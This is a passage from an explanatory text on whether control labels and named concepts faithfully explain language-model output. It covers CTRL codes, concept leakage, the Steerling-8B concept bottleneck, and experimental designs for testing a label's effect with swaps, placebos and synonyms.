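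Under the code "Wikipedia", 35.9 percent of the texts about men and 29.3 percent of those about women were favourable. Under "Opinion", the figures were 26.5 and 16.2 percent, while unfavourable texts increased by only about 3 points. On a separate measure of sentiment, texts under CTRL's codes for opinions and thoughts tended to be more emotional in both directions, as a reader would expect. The "Opinion" code therefore partly fits its name, but it also made CTRL less complimentary about people, which a reader would not guess from the name.

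The examples Keskar and colleagues printed show similar surprises. Under the code "Relationships", CTRL continued "My neighbor is" with "a jerk and I don't know what to do", and laid the text out as a forum post with a title and a body. Someone who picked that code to get a scene about friendship or love would not have gotten one here.

The same word can have different effects in different labels. When given a made-up CNN web address containing "star-spotted", CTRL wrote about astronomers discovering a bright object. It wrote about an actress seen in New York when the word appeared in an entertainment site's address.

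### Information that the name leaves out

Concept leakage occurs when a labelled variable carries information that its name does not mention. The term comes from work on concept bottleneck models, which estimate named concepts from the input and then use those estimates to make a prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) credits Mahinpei and colleagues with identifying the problem in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They found significant leakage when a model learned its concepts and its final task together, even if training kept the concepts uncorrelated with each other.

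*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to "soft" labels, which are probabilities rather than a plain yes or no. For example, a system might estimate how likely a scene is to involve rivals and pass that number to a writer. During training, it might learn to output 0.91 for rivals at work and 0.93 for rivals in sport. A person would read both numbers as "rivals", but the writer could use the difference to tell an office from a football pitch. Even concepts unrelated to the task can therefore lead to accurate predictions.

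Rounding the numbers to yes or no removes this route, but Mahinpei and colleagues warn that leakage may remain a problem whichever form the labels take. For instance, a network could use unusual combinations of several yes-or-no labels as a code.

A control label that is a plain word, such as "sports", can carry information beyond the word's ordinary meaning if the training texts supply it. Suppose 80 percent of the articles labelled "sports" are about men, and 50 percent of the other articles are. A model trained on them may give "he" a probability of 0.8 after "The new captain said that" under "sports", and 0.5 under another label. The "sports" label then raises the log probability of "he" by log₂(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.7 bits. If the model writes "he", the label is part of the reason, though a reader would not guess this from the word "sports".

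Here the imbalance comes from the articles, and their labels may all be correct. Leakage in the narrower sense can arise if a selector and a writer are trained together. Pronouns are easier to predict if the label indicates a character's gender, so the selector might begin to pick "sports" for scenes about men even when the scenes involve no sport. The label would then no longer reliably describe the topic.

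Dhamala and colleagues measured something similar to the sports example by having CTRL continue about 10,000 sentence openings about professions, such as "A flight nurse is a registered". They classified each text as male, female or neutral by its most strongly gendered word. On average across four groups of professions, CTRL wrote 2.94 male texts for every female one with the "Wikipedia" code and 1.85 with the "Opinion" code. The openings were the same, so the code caused the difference, although neither code's name mentions gender.

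The size of the difference is less certain. Most texts were neutral, and the averages depend heavily on science and technology, where CTRL generated only 18 female texts under "Wikipedia" and 20 under "Opinion". Adding up the texts from all four groups gives smaller ratios of about 1.9 and 1.4.

The same could be true of Mara's torn page. The label "rivals" did not seem to explain why she tore it off a board rather than a wall. It might explain this if most rivals in the training stories worked in offices with noticeboards, but only someone who knew those stories could tell.

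### When one tool labels, steers and scores

Developers often use a classifier or parser to check whether the text fits the label. The result is hard to interpret if the same tool also labelled the training data or steered the writing. For example, a tool might report a contrast whenever it finds the word "but". A model trained on its labels would learn to write "but" when given the label "contrast". The tool would then count "Mara wanted the job, but she applied for it" as correct, even though wanting a job and applying for it do not contrast.

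Such an evaluation is circular because high control accuracy may show only that the model's output matches the tool's labels. RELIST, the story generator by Vijjini and colleagues, comes close to this circularity. The same sentiment tool labelled its training plots and scored its finished stories, even though the tool's labels often differed from human ones.

Even a fairly accurate tool can give misleading results when it also steers the text. Suppose a language model proposes 100 clauses, of which 10 are real contrasts. A parser correctly labels 9 of these as contrasts and wrongly labels 9 of the other 90 as contrasts, so it is right about 90 of the 100 clauses. If the program picks one of the 18 clauses labelled as contrasts, it has only an even chance of getting a real contrast, but control would appear to succeed every time when checked with the same parser.

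Zingale and Kalita used the same parser to steer their system and to score it, but not to label training data. They also asked three native English speakers to rate 20 completions for each relation. The raters first judged whether the text was fluent and sensible. They saw the requested relation only after that, and then rated how well the text fitted it on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Requested relation | Parser finds the relation | Average human rating of fit |
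|---|---|---|
| Joint (adds another point) | 100% | 4.02 |
| Contrast | 95.0% | 3.97 |
| Elaboration | 95.0% | 3.70 |
| Manner or means | 82.5% | 3.57 |
| Cause | 96.3% | 3.47 |
| Condition | 58.8% | 3.25 |
| Evaluation | 33.8% | 2.47 |
| All relations | 80.2% | 3.49 |

The relations rank in nearly the same order in both columns, so the parser's scores probably reflect something that people recognise too. The main exception is Cause, which the parser found in almost every completion but people rated below four other relations for fit.

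The average of 3.49 is harder to interpret because there is no baseline. The raters also read 70 completions written without a requested relation, but they could not rate these for fit. The high rating for "joint" may mean little, since people can read almost any further statement as another point. Zingale and Kalita acknowledge the missing baseline and concede that text can satisfy the parser without having the requested relation.

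### How well people and parsers recognise a relation

Replacing the parser with human judges removes the circularity, but people don't always agree on what relation a text contains. Ko and Li (2020), in *Assessing Discourse Relations in Language Generation from GPT-2*, tested this with a model that is now very old. They took sentences with two clauses and hid the connective between them, such as "but" or "because". Five people then chose the kind of connective that fitted best: cause or condition, contrast, time, simple addition, or none.

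One set of 1,200 sentences came from a version of GPT-2 trained further on conversations. The other 1,200 came from the unmodified model, which received the start of a sentence and a connective and wrote the rest. Ko and Li measured agreement among the five people with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.508 for the first set and 0.382 for the second. All five people gave the same answer for 40.9 percent of the sentences in the first set and 27.7 percent in the second.

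In the second set, the connective worked much like a supplied label. At least three people agreed on a relation for 83.5 percent of the sentences, and in about three quarters of these the relation matched the connective given to GPT-2. The match rate was 92.6 percent where all five people agreed, but 53.2 percent where only three did. Some of the disagreement came from GPT-2's poor writing, a problem newer models have largely overcome. But Ko and Li also found sentences in which more than one relation was reasonable, and better writing would not remove those. If a clause both explains and contrasts, the label "contrast" can be correct without being the one most readers would choose.

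Parsers also still make many mistakes. Gessler and Zeldes (2026), in *Worth Their Weights?*, compared current parsers on texts that linguists annotated by hand. Each parser had to turn a text into a tree of relations like those RSTGen follows, combining clauses into larger and larger blocks. The score runs from 0 to 100, and a block counts only if its boundaries, relation and the relative importance of its parts are all correct. The best parser reached 55.1 on newspaper articles, a new record for parsing plain text. The best score was 46.5 on a collection of 16 kinds of writing and speech, which uses a finer set of 32 relations.

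These scores are for whole trees, so they understate how often a parser names a single relation correctly. For control labels, it is fairer to count only the blocks whose boundaries the parser found. The best parser for newspaper articles scored 76.7 for boundaries alone and 56.4 for boundaries and relations together, so it named the right relation for about 74 percent of the blocks it found (56.4/76.7). The same calculation gives about 65 percent for the mixed collection. Relations within one short sentence, like those that Zingale and Kalita requested, may be easier to name.

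A parser's mistakes can also change the meaning a model learns for a label. Gessler and Zeldes examined the errors of two parsers and found that both overused common relations, especially elaboration. A model trained on such output would learn an "elaboration" that includes some causes, contrasts and other relations.

Prompting a large general-purpose model did not solve the problem. With some annotated examples in its prompt but no further training, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 28.2 on the newspaper articles. The score was low partly because the model failed to produce a well-formed tree for 9 of the 38 articles, and each of these counted as zero. It might do better if it only had to name one relation at a time.

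### Correct tags beside the wrong explanation

A label can also accurately describe something other than the text beside it. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained a small language model to explain short computer programs. The model read a program, wrote an explanation in ordinary English, and then added tags for properties such as the kind of algorithm and how its running time grows with input length.

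The model was trained to predict the next word and, as a second goal, to let a small classifier recover the correct tags from its internal states for the explanation. In the first run with twelve tags per program, which used a very small model trained from scratch, the classifier recovered 98.6 percent of the tags, compared with 28.6 percent without the second goal. The model therefore had information about the program in its internal states while it processed the explanation.

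Ananthula and Kumarappan repeated the experiment with the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and its standard tokenizer. This time the classifier recovered every tag, and about 98 percent of the tags the model wrote were correct. But the written tags were about as accurate without the second goal, so that goal did not cause their accuracy.

GPT-2's explanations were fluent but usually wrong. The model correctly tagged selection sort, which orders a list by repeatedly finding the smallest remaining item, as having a running time that grows with the square of the list's length. But its explanation began "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave a running time proportional to the list's length. It also explained a program that encrypts text as one that searches for palindromes. The stated running time was correct in only about 18 percent of the explanations that Ananthula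 and Kumarappan reviewed, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing among three options.

This failure is less surprising than it sounds, because the model was deliberately trained on programs paired with explanations of other programs. The result does not show that models trained on matching explanations would make the same mistake. The second goal could not correct the mismatch, and increasing its importance up to 10,000-fold did not improve the explanations, because it rewarded the model for its internal states and not for the words it wrote.

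The program came first, then the explanation, then the tags, so the tags could not have steered the explanation. Each tag meant what its name says, but it described the program rather than the explanation. A reader who saw the tag for running time under the explanation would naturally take it as a summary of the explanation. Readers can make a similar mistake with control labels when a selector picks them from the context. The label "rivals" may accurately describe the story so far even if the next sentence shows two friends.

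### Redefining a label by its effects

Someone who wants to keep using labels as explanations could define them by their measured effects instead of relying on their names. Developers would generate many texts under each label, using the same contexts for each label, and measure what changes. "Opinion" would then mean something like "more emotional, less favourable to the people it describes, and less often about men than text under 'Wikipedia'", rather than "expresses an opinion". This definition is accurate for the openings that Dhamala and colleagues tested, and it would help a developer choose between the two labels.

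Keskar and colleagues already treat CTRL's codes somewhat like this. They describe each code as pointing to a part of the training data, so "Opinion" would just name a source.

If a label is defined by its measured effects, the reader loses the familiar meaning that made it useful. People understand "rivals" at once because they know what rivals are like. If the word means "somewhat more hostile, usually set in an office, and more likely to involve men", they have to look it up, and a number would do just as well as a name. They could also no longer use the ordinary meaning to work out what the label implies in a situation nobody has measured, such as how two rivals might behave at a wedding.

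Measured definitions also apply only to the model and contexts in which they were measured. Retraining the model or using it for another kind of text could change a label's effects. If developers never check whether "rivals" makes offices more likely to appear in the text, their definition will leave offices out, just as the ordinary name does. If they define "rivals" as whatever effect the label has, the definition would be true of any label and wouldn't help the reader understand why Mara tore down the page.

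A compromise is to keep the ordinary name and list the main exceptions, for example "rivals (also makes office scenes more likely)". This works if most of the label's effect matches its name and the exceptions are few. If hostility is only a small part of what "rivals" changes, renaming the label is more honest, even if no ordinary word fits.

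## Models whose predictions are computed from labelled concepts

A control label in a language model's input can have no effect on the text, or an effect that the label's name does not describe. Some developers therefore build named variables into the calculation that produces each word. A reader can then see how much each variable added to a word's score.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named variables from which a model computes its prediction. Koh and colleagues introduced the design for classifiers in 2020. To identify a bird in a photograph, such a model might first estimate whether the bird has a hooked beak or webbed feet, and then predict the species from those estimates alone. In the simplest version, each species' score is a weighted sum of the estimates. Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the species, and it penalises mistakes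 in either.

Text is harder, because no list of concepts determines the next word. Knowing that a passage is legal and formal barely helps predict whether a comma comes next. Later versions that generate text or images therefore add unnamed variables, which carry whatever information the named ones leave out.

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs, follows this approach. Its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026), describes about 33,000 named concepts and about 100,000 unnamed ones that the model developed during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of how Guide Labs built the model.

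### Where the named concepts come from

No suitable list of concepts existed for so much text, so Guide Labs built a system called Atlas to produce one:

1. Atlas split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model tagged each passage for qualities such as topic, purpose and tone. A passage about catching rare Pokémon got the tags "video-games", "how-to" and "informative", among others.
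2. The result was 14 million different tags. Atlas grouped those with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", and discarded incoherent groups. A language model named the remaining groups, and Atlas merged near-duplicates. The developers added short lists of their own, including about 80 kinds of tone, for a total of 33,732 concepts.
3. Guide Labs trained a smaller model on 2.3 million of the tagged passages to recognise these concepts. That model then labelled the whole training collection of about 11 billion passages.

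These labels were added after the fact, nearly all of them by language models. Another language model rated from 1 to 5 how well the assigned concepts fitted new passages. The average rating was 2.94, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present. A passage labelled "legal" may therefore barely touch on the law.

The labels apply to whole passages, but Steerling-8B computes an activation between 0 and 1 for every concept at each word position. Training combines these activations into the probability that the concept appears somewhere in the passage:

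1 − (1 − k₁) · (1 − k₂) · (1 − k₃) · …

Here k₁ is the concept's activation at the first position, k₂ at the second, and so on. Two positions with an activation of 0.5 give a probability of 0.75. Training raises this probability if the passage has the label and lowers it if it doesn't, so the model has to learn which words express the concept without labels on individual words.

### How a word's score splits into concepts

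Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, so it fills in blanks instead of writing strictly from left to right. It starts with a block of 64 blanks and repeatedly fills the one with the most confident prediction. For each blank, the network computes a vector h that summarises its information about that position. An ordinary model would then compare h with a vector for each word in its vocabulary to give the word a score, called a logit. Words with higher logits are more probable.

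The concept layer sits just before this last step. It computes the activation of each concept from h and multiplies it by a vector that belongs to the concept. Adding up the results gives a named part and an unnamed part, and whatever is left of h is the residual:

h = named part + unnamed part + residual

The last step only multiplies and adds, so each word's score splits in the same way. A concept contributes

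activation × (concept's vector · word's vector),

and these contributions, together with that of the residual, add up exactly to the score.

Suppose the model has to fill the blank in "Mara asked Tobias to ___ the agreement." These invented figures show how the scores of two candidates might split:

| | "terminate" | "end" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "legal" | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| "formal tone" | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
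| Unnamed concepts | 1.7 | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| Residual | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Score | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

Removing the contribution of "formal tone" at this step lowers the score of "terminate" from 6.0 to 5.0. We can work this out from the table without running the model again.

We need the other words' scores to know whether the model would still prefer "terminate" with a score of 5.0. The ratio between two words' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their scores. With a lead of 0.5, "terminate" is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely as "end". Without "formal tone", "terminate" scores 5.0 and "end" scores 5.3, so "end" is about 1.35 times as likely.

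So "legal" contributes the most to the score of "terminate", but it has little effect on the choice between "terminate" and "end" because it raises the score of "end" almost as much. "Formal tone" decides that choice. Steerling-8B's standard explanation ranks concepts by how much they contributed to the words the model produced, so it would put "legal" first. One can answer the contrastive question by applying the same formula to the difference between two words' scores.

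Contributions can also be negative, so removing a concept can make a word more likely. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, the scores of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" went up. They now subtract a concept's contribution only from the words whose scores it raises.

### Five conditions for an interpretable model

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training leads to explanations that meet five conditions, some causal and some semantic.

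| Condition | Kind | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | Causal | The variables in the explanation are part of the calculation that produces the output. |
| Agreement | Causal | The explanation predicts how much an edit to a variable will change the score, within a stated tolerance. |
| Validity | Causal | Training has prepared the model for edits of this kind. |
| Interpretation | Semantic | The name and description of each variable fit what it encodes. |
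| Coverage | Semantic | The variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest. |

A model can meet the causal conditions but fail the semantic ones. Suppose the variable called "formal tone" responds to contracts, whatever their tone. Removing the variable would still lower the score of "terminate" by 1.0, as the explanation predicts, but the reader would learn the wrong reason. Concept leakage is one such failure, and *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) illustrates how leakage can make a model unfaithful to its own concept predictions.

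Validity matters because a model may behave strangely in an internal state that never occurred in training, just as it may when a swap test gives it an unfamiliar pair of label and context. Madsen and colleagues want edits to concepts to keep the activations within the range the model normally produces.

The causal conditions roughly correspond to the premise that the text depends on the label, and interpretation roughly corresponds to the premise that the label has the effect its name describes. None of the five conditions requires an explanation to answer the reader's question, so an explanation that ranks "legal" first could meet all of them and still mislead someone who wants to know why the model did not write "end".

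### What Guide Labs measured

The published measurements of Steerling-8B come from its developer, Guide Labs, and there seem to be no independent tests yet. Guide Labs has released the model's weights, so other researchers could run such tests.

Madsen and colleagues report a coverage of 87.6 percent for the model before instruction training. To calculate it, they take the absolute values of the named, unnamed and residual contributions to a word's score, and divide the sum of the first two by the sum of all three. They then average this ratio over many words. For "terminate" in the example, the ratio is (3.5 + 1.7) / 6.0, or about 87 percent.

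But the 1.7 comes from unnamed concepts. The named ones account for only 3.5 of the 6.0 points, or 58 percent, and the published average does not show their share in Steerling-8B. Guide Labs trained the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever the named ones left out, so high coverage partly shows that this large catch-all works. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that some of the unnamed concepts track British spelling, typographic errors or the word "you" in six languages. People can therefore name some of these concepts afterwards, but the coverage figure includes them even if nobody has named them.

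Ignoring minus signs can also make coverage look better than it is. If the named concepts contribute 5 points, the unnamed ones −5 and the residual 1, coverage is 10/11, or 91 percent. But the concepts' contributions cancel out, so the score of 1 equals the residual's contribution.

The named and unnamed parts can also overlap. If an unnamed concept also responds to legal language, the contribution of "legal" understates how much that language mattered. The overlap increased sharply late in the main training run. Madsen and colleagues' measure of the overlap was 19 percent lower after further training with a revised penalty.

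#### Detecting and naming concepts

Guide Labs reports an AUC of 96.2 percent for detecting named concepts in new text. This means, roughly, that given one passage with a concept and one without it, the model gives the first a higher activation 96.2 percent of the time. The correct answers presumably come from Atlas, so the figure measures agreement with Atlas's labels, including its mistakes.

Madsen and colleagues tested whether the names make sense to people by listing words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept. Nine people looked at lists for 100 concepts and tried to name each concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55 percent of cases, were unsure in 27 percent, and considered the words incoherent in 17 percent.

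In a second round, eight people rated how well names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names people wrote in the first round. Names of related but different concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how they were picked.

This is good evidence that Atlas's names suit many of the labelled passages. However, the word lists came from those passages, not from Steerling-8B, so the results would have been the same without the model. A separate test comes closer to the interpretation condition. For a random sample of concepts, Madsen and colleagues took the words whose scores each concept raised most and had a language model rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

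#### Steering with concepts

If a vector represents the concept it is named after, adding it to the model's internal state should make that concept appear in the text. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a test of this with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each, in which a language model scored the results. The average score for the presence of the concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while the score for text quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371.

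Madsen and colleagues ran a similar test with 72 concepts, scoring both qualities from 0 to 2. They also compared steering with simply putting the concept's name and description in the prompt:

| Method | Concept present | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 |
| Concept vector added | 1.072 | 0.972 |
| Concept vector added, after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 |

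Before the further training, about a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, no matter how strongly Madsen and colleagues added those concepts' vectors. They attribute this to the absence of such additions from the model's earlier training. The validity condition describes this problem.

The further training therefore included short phases that trained the model to respond to added vectors. One goal was to activate the vector's concept, and another was to make words associated with that concept more likely. The second goal was necessary because an active concept did not always produce text that expressed it. Some concept vectors also favoured unrelated words.

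These tests show that the vectors can steer the text, but they provide less evidence about the split of a word's score. Steering adds the vector in earlier layers, where it can affect much of the later calculation, whereas the split concerns only the last step.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that editing concepts reduced harmful answers from 80 to 29 percent on a set of dangerous prompts. The edits suppressed concepts that were active in harmful answers, but they also copied the activation pattern of the refusal "I cannot help with that," so the result doesn't show that the suppressed concepts had caused the harmful answers. The company says it has only begun to test how reliable the method is.

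#### The cost in capability

The concept layer makes up about 4 percent of Steerling-8B's parameters. To measure its effect on performance, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it and fitted curves to their errors. They conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small, fixed amount, regardless of model size. In the same experiments, coverage rose with the computation used for training, although Steerling-8B's 87.6 percent was below the 91.5 percent that one of their fits predicted.

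Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2 for LLaMA 2 7B, 60.0 for LLaMA 3 8B and 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B. These three are older open models of similar size that were trained with more computation. Models in the full comparison used 2 to 16 times as much computation as Steerling-8B. After instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 percent on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 55.4 for LLaMA 3 8B and 51.7 for OLMo 2 7B.

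Differences in training data and computation may account for much of these gaps. Developers would have to train the same model without the concept layer to measure how much the layer itself lowers performance at this size.

### Whether the concepts drive the output

In *simulus shortform* on the forum LessWrong, simulus objected that training concepts to match labels could make a model appear interpretable even if the concepts don't affect its decisions. The network might satisfy the training goal by learning to recognise legal passages but choose its words in some other way, so accurate detection would not show that it uses the concepts to choose them.

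Steerling-8B adds the contribution of "legal" to the score of "terminate", so deleting it lowers that score by 2.5. If "legal" were only a detector running alongside the main calculation, deleting it would change nothing. The claim that the concepts have no effect on the score is therefore false, at least for edits at the last step.

But the residual weakens this reply. The residual is whatever remains of h after subtracting the concepts, so the concepts and the residual always add up to h. If the concept layer had missed "legal" and given it an activation of zero, with everything else unchanged, the residual would have contributed the missing 2.5 points and "terminate" would still have scored 6.0. Deleting the contribution while keeping the old residual gives 3.5, which is also correct but answers a different question.

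Any vector in any model can be written as an exact sum of chosen parts and a residual, so the exact sum is not evidence that the model relies on the concepts. That evidence has to come from how Guide Labs trained the model and from what happens to its predictions when the residual is removed.

During the main training run, the program replaced the named part at least half the time with one built from Atlas's labels. It also randomly dropped some of the residual. Both measures encourage the last step to rely on the concepts. Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, so the model's predictions probably did not depend mainly on the residual. But the test left the unnamed concepts in place, and the predictions may have depended heavily on those.

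An earlier version of the design had no residual. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a concept layer that passes only the named and unnamed concepts to the last step. If that layer failed to detect "legal", the score would change unless the unnamed concepts compensated, so the reply to the objection is stronger for this version. Madsen and colleagues tested leaving out the residual, which makes coverage 100 percent by definition, but kept it because performance dropped too much without it.

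The additive design does not explain why a concept was active. The concept layer computes its activations from h, after most of the network's computation is done. By then h may strongly favour "terminate", and that may be why the layer registers a formal tone. This resembles a model that writes the label "rivals" because its internal state already favours a hostile sentence. Madsen and colleagues do not claim to explain why concepts activate, since their definition covers only specified questions about the output and not every part of the network.

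Ismail and colleagues partly answer this by tracing an activation back to the words of the prompt. For a given word, their method starts with the vector for a blank, changes it in small steps into the word's vector, and adds up how strongly the concept's activation responds along the way. This might show that the word "agreement" did most to activate the concept "legal". But it would not show how the network got from the word to the concept, or why it treated this agreement as a legal matter and not as a promise between friends.

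### Bottlenecks throughout the network

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with bottlenecks further into the network, but their features have no names. A language model of this type has many layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Mack and colleagues put a bottleneck in front of every feed-forward part. The bottleneck represents the incoming vector with a small number of active features picked from a very large set, and the feed-forward part receives only this representation.

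Learning and storing so many features for every layer would take too much memory, so the program calculates each feature's vector from its number in the list. It uses a fixed rule based on whether certain counts of binary digits are odd or even, a property called parity, hence the name. No labels guide the training, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

Mack and colleagues compared these features with those from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to find features in a finished model. They edited features to change a model's answer on three simple tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun for a name. The parity model needed fewer edits, which suggests its features are closer to the ones its calculation depends on. But its features scored lower on an automated test of how easily they can be described in words.

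The bottlenecks also add much more computation than Guide Labs reports for its concept layer. Mack and colleagues estimate that a parity model with 1.3 billion parameters takes 8 to 14 times as much computation to train as an ordinary model that performs equally well. But the bottlenecks cover calculations in every layer, not just the last step, although information can still pass between words through attention without going through a bottleneck.

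## How to test a label's faithfulness

The story generator that wrote about Mara has no concept layer to inspect, but anyone who can set its labels can run a controlled experiment to test whether "rivals" affects the text. The program continues the same scenes under different labels, and people compare the results.

### Swapping the label

The tester first has to turn the claim "the label explains the sentence," which is too vague to test, into a prediction that could be false, such as "In scenes between two colleagues, the next sentence will show rivalry more often under 'rivals' than under 'friends'." This prediction names the attribute, the alternative label and the kind of scene. It is about how often rivalry appears, because a label, unlike the rubrics that Somov and colleagues edited, does not imply one correct output.

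The tester then takes these steps:

1. Collect 200 story openings of the kind people use the generator for, each ending just before the program would pick a label. These are the contexts.
2. Bypass the selector and assign labels at random, which removes the confounding between scene and label. Because the program can start again from the same opening, the tester can also run every opening under every label, in random order.
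3. Have the program write the next sentence from scratch, with all other settings unchanged. If an editing step follows, keep the edited sentence, since that is the one readers get.
4. Remove the labels, shuffle the sentences, and have at least two people judge whether each sentence shows rivalry.
5. Subtract the share of sentences that show rivalry under "friends" from the share under "rivals".

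The judges may read the opening but should not see the two versions of a sentence side by side, because that would encourage them to look for a difference. A classifier can replace the judges, but the evaluation is circular if the same classifier was used to label the training data or steer the text.

The tester should fix the prediction, the contexts and the judges' question before looking at any results. Someone who decides what counts as rivalry after reading the sentences can easily find an effect that isn't there.

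### Four controls

A difference between "rivals" and "friends" shows that the label matters, but not which of the two labels causes the difference or whether its meaning contributes. Four more versions of each sentence help to answer these questions.

The program writes the sentence without a label. Comparing the result with the labelled versions shows whether "rivals" adds hostility, "friends" removes it, or both. This baseline is fair only if the program was also trained on unlabelled text.

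A **placebo label** is a familiar label without relevant content, such as "scene". If hostility rises as much under "scene" as under "rivals", the rise comes from having a label at all. For a model trained on a fixed set of labels, developers can create a placebo by attaching "scene" to randomly chosen training sentences, so that the label appears in training but carries no information about the characters.

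One test replaces the label with a synonym, such as "adversaries" for "rivals". If the model writes much the same kind of sentence under both labels, the effect probably comes from the word's meaning and not from some peculiarity of "rivals" in the training data. This control works best for general-purpose models that receive the label in a prompt. A model that learned its labels as arbitrary codes may use "rivals" reliably without treating "adversaries" the same way, so a failed synonym test is only weak evidence that it uses "rivals" unreliably.

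A made-up label such as "blorf" shows how an unfamiliar label affects the text. If "blorf" makes the characters hostile, as the label "rivals" does, the effect of "rivals" may come from disrupting the model rather than from the word's meaning.

### A worked example

Suppose the program continues each of the 200 openings once under every label, and the judges reach these invented results:

| Label | Sentences that show rivalry | Share |
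|---|---|---|
| "rivals" | 150 | 75% |
| "adversaries" (synonym) | 138 | 69% |
| "blorf" (nonsense) | 88 | 44% |
| "scene" (placebo) | 84 | 42% |
| No label | 80 | 40% |
| "friends" | 60 | 30% |

Replacing "friends" with "rivals" raises the share by 45 points, from 30 to 75 percent. Compared with the placebo, "rivals" raises the share by 33 points and "friends" lowers it by 12. The placebo, the nonsense token and the missing label give nearly the same result, so little of the effect comes from having a label or from the label being unfamiliar. The synonym has almost as large an effect as the original label.

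The 45-point difference is an estimate, and another 200 openings would give a somewhat different figure. To calculate the margin of error, the tester needs to compare the two results for each opening. Suppose 100 openings led to rivalry only under "rivals", 10 only under "friends", 50 under both and 40 under neither. These openings have differences of +1, −1, 0 and 0 respectively. The average is (100 − 10) / 200 = 0.45, and the standard deviation is about 0.59. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 200 gives a standard error of about 0.042, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 37 to 53 points.

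Generating more sentences for each opening makes the estimate only somewhat more precise, because continuations of the same opening tend to be alike. Ten continuations of a scene about sabotage, for example, will probably all be hostile. With ten sentences per opening and label, the comparison uses 4,000 sentences, but its margin of error is wider than the 3 points or so on either side that 4,000 independent sentences would give. Adding continuations of one scene also doesn't show how the model would continue other scenes.

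The tester should calculate one effect for each of the 200 openings and base the uncertainty on how much those effects vary. If their standard deviation is 40 points, the margin of error is about 5.5 points. If many openings come from the same story, their effects are not independent, and the tester should treat each story as one unit.

Another way to find the margin is to draw 200 openings at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculate the effect. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) used this method to compare ways of finding the input words that matter most to a classifier, redrawing both the test examples and the trained models 100,000 times. Redrawing the openings is enough for a claim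 about one story generator, but a claim about a way of training story generators requires several trained copies, because chance affects training too.

Other results would support different conclusions:

| Pattern | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| "Rivals" is well above the placebo and the synonym is close to "rivals" | The writer uses the label, and the effect fits its name |
| All versions are about equal | The test found no effect of the label on rivalry |
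| All labels, including the placebo, are equally far above no label | Having a label matters, but its content does not |
| The nonsense token is close to "rivals", and the placebo is close to no label | Unfamiliarity may explain the effect |
| "Rivals" is well above the placebo, but the synonym is not | The effect may be tied to this particular label and not to the word's meaning |
| "Friends" is well below the placebo, but "rivals" equals it | "Friends" reduces rivalry, and "rivals" adds none |

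Equal results do not prove that the label has no effect. With a margin of 8 points, the test could miss a small effect. And if the openings are so hostile that 95 percent of the sentences show rivalry even under "friends", the "rivals" label can raise that share by at most 5 points.

The 45 points are also an average, so they do not show that the "rivals" label caused Mara's torn page. To test that, the tester has to run her scene many times under each label. If 90 of 100 continuations show rivalry under "rivals" and 85 do under "friends", the scene would probably have turned hostile under either label.

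### Where these tests come from

Researchers developed most of these tests for the explanations and reasoning that models write in ordinary sentences. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, where "labels" means answers, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) studied small models that wrote an answer together with an explanation. As they added more noise to the input, answers and explanations broke down at about the same noise level. The input words that mattered most for the answer also tended to matter for the explanation, and vice versa.

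Wiegreffe and colleagues present these results as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. Their tests might show that the story generator's label "rivals" and the torn page depend on the same words in the story. That would also happen if the story caused both and the label had no influence, so a swap is the stronger test.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) came closer to the label swap in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They changed this reasoning in four ways, each meant to rule out a different way it could be unfaithful:

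- Cutting the reasoning short tested whether the answer was settled before the reasoning ended. The nearest control for a label is to leave it out.
- Adding a mistake and having the model continue from there tested whether it used what it had written. This resembles a label swap.
- Paraphrasing the reasoning tested whether the exact wording carried hidden information, as the synonym does for a label.
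- Replacing the reasoning with dots tested whether the extra length alone helped, as the placebo does.

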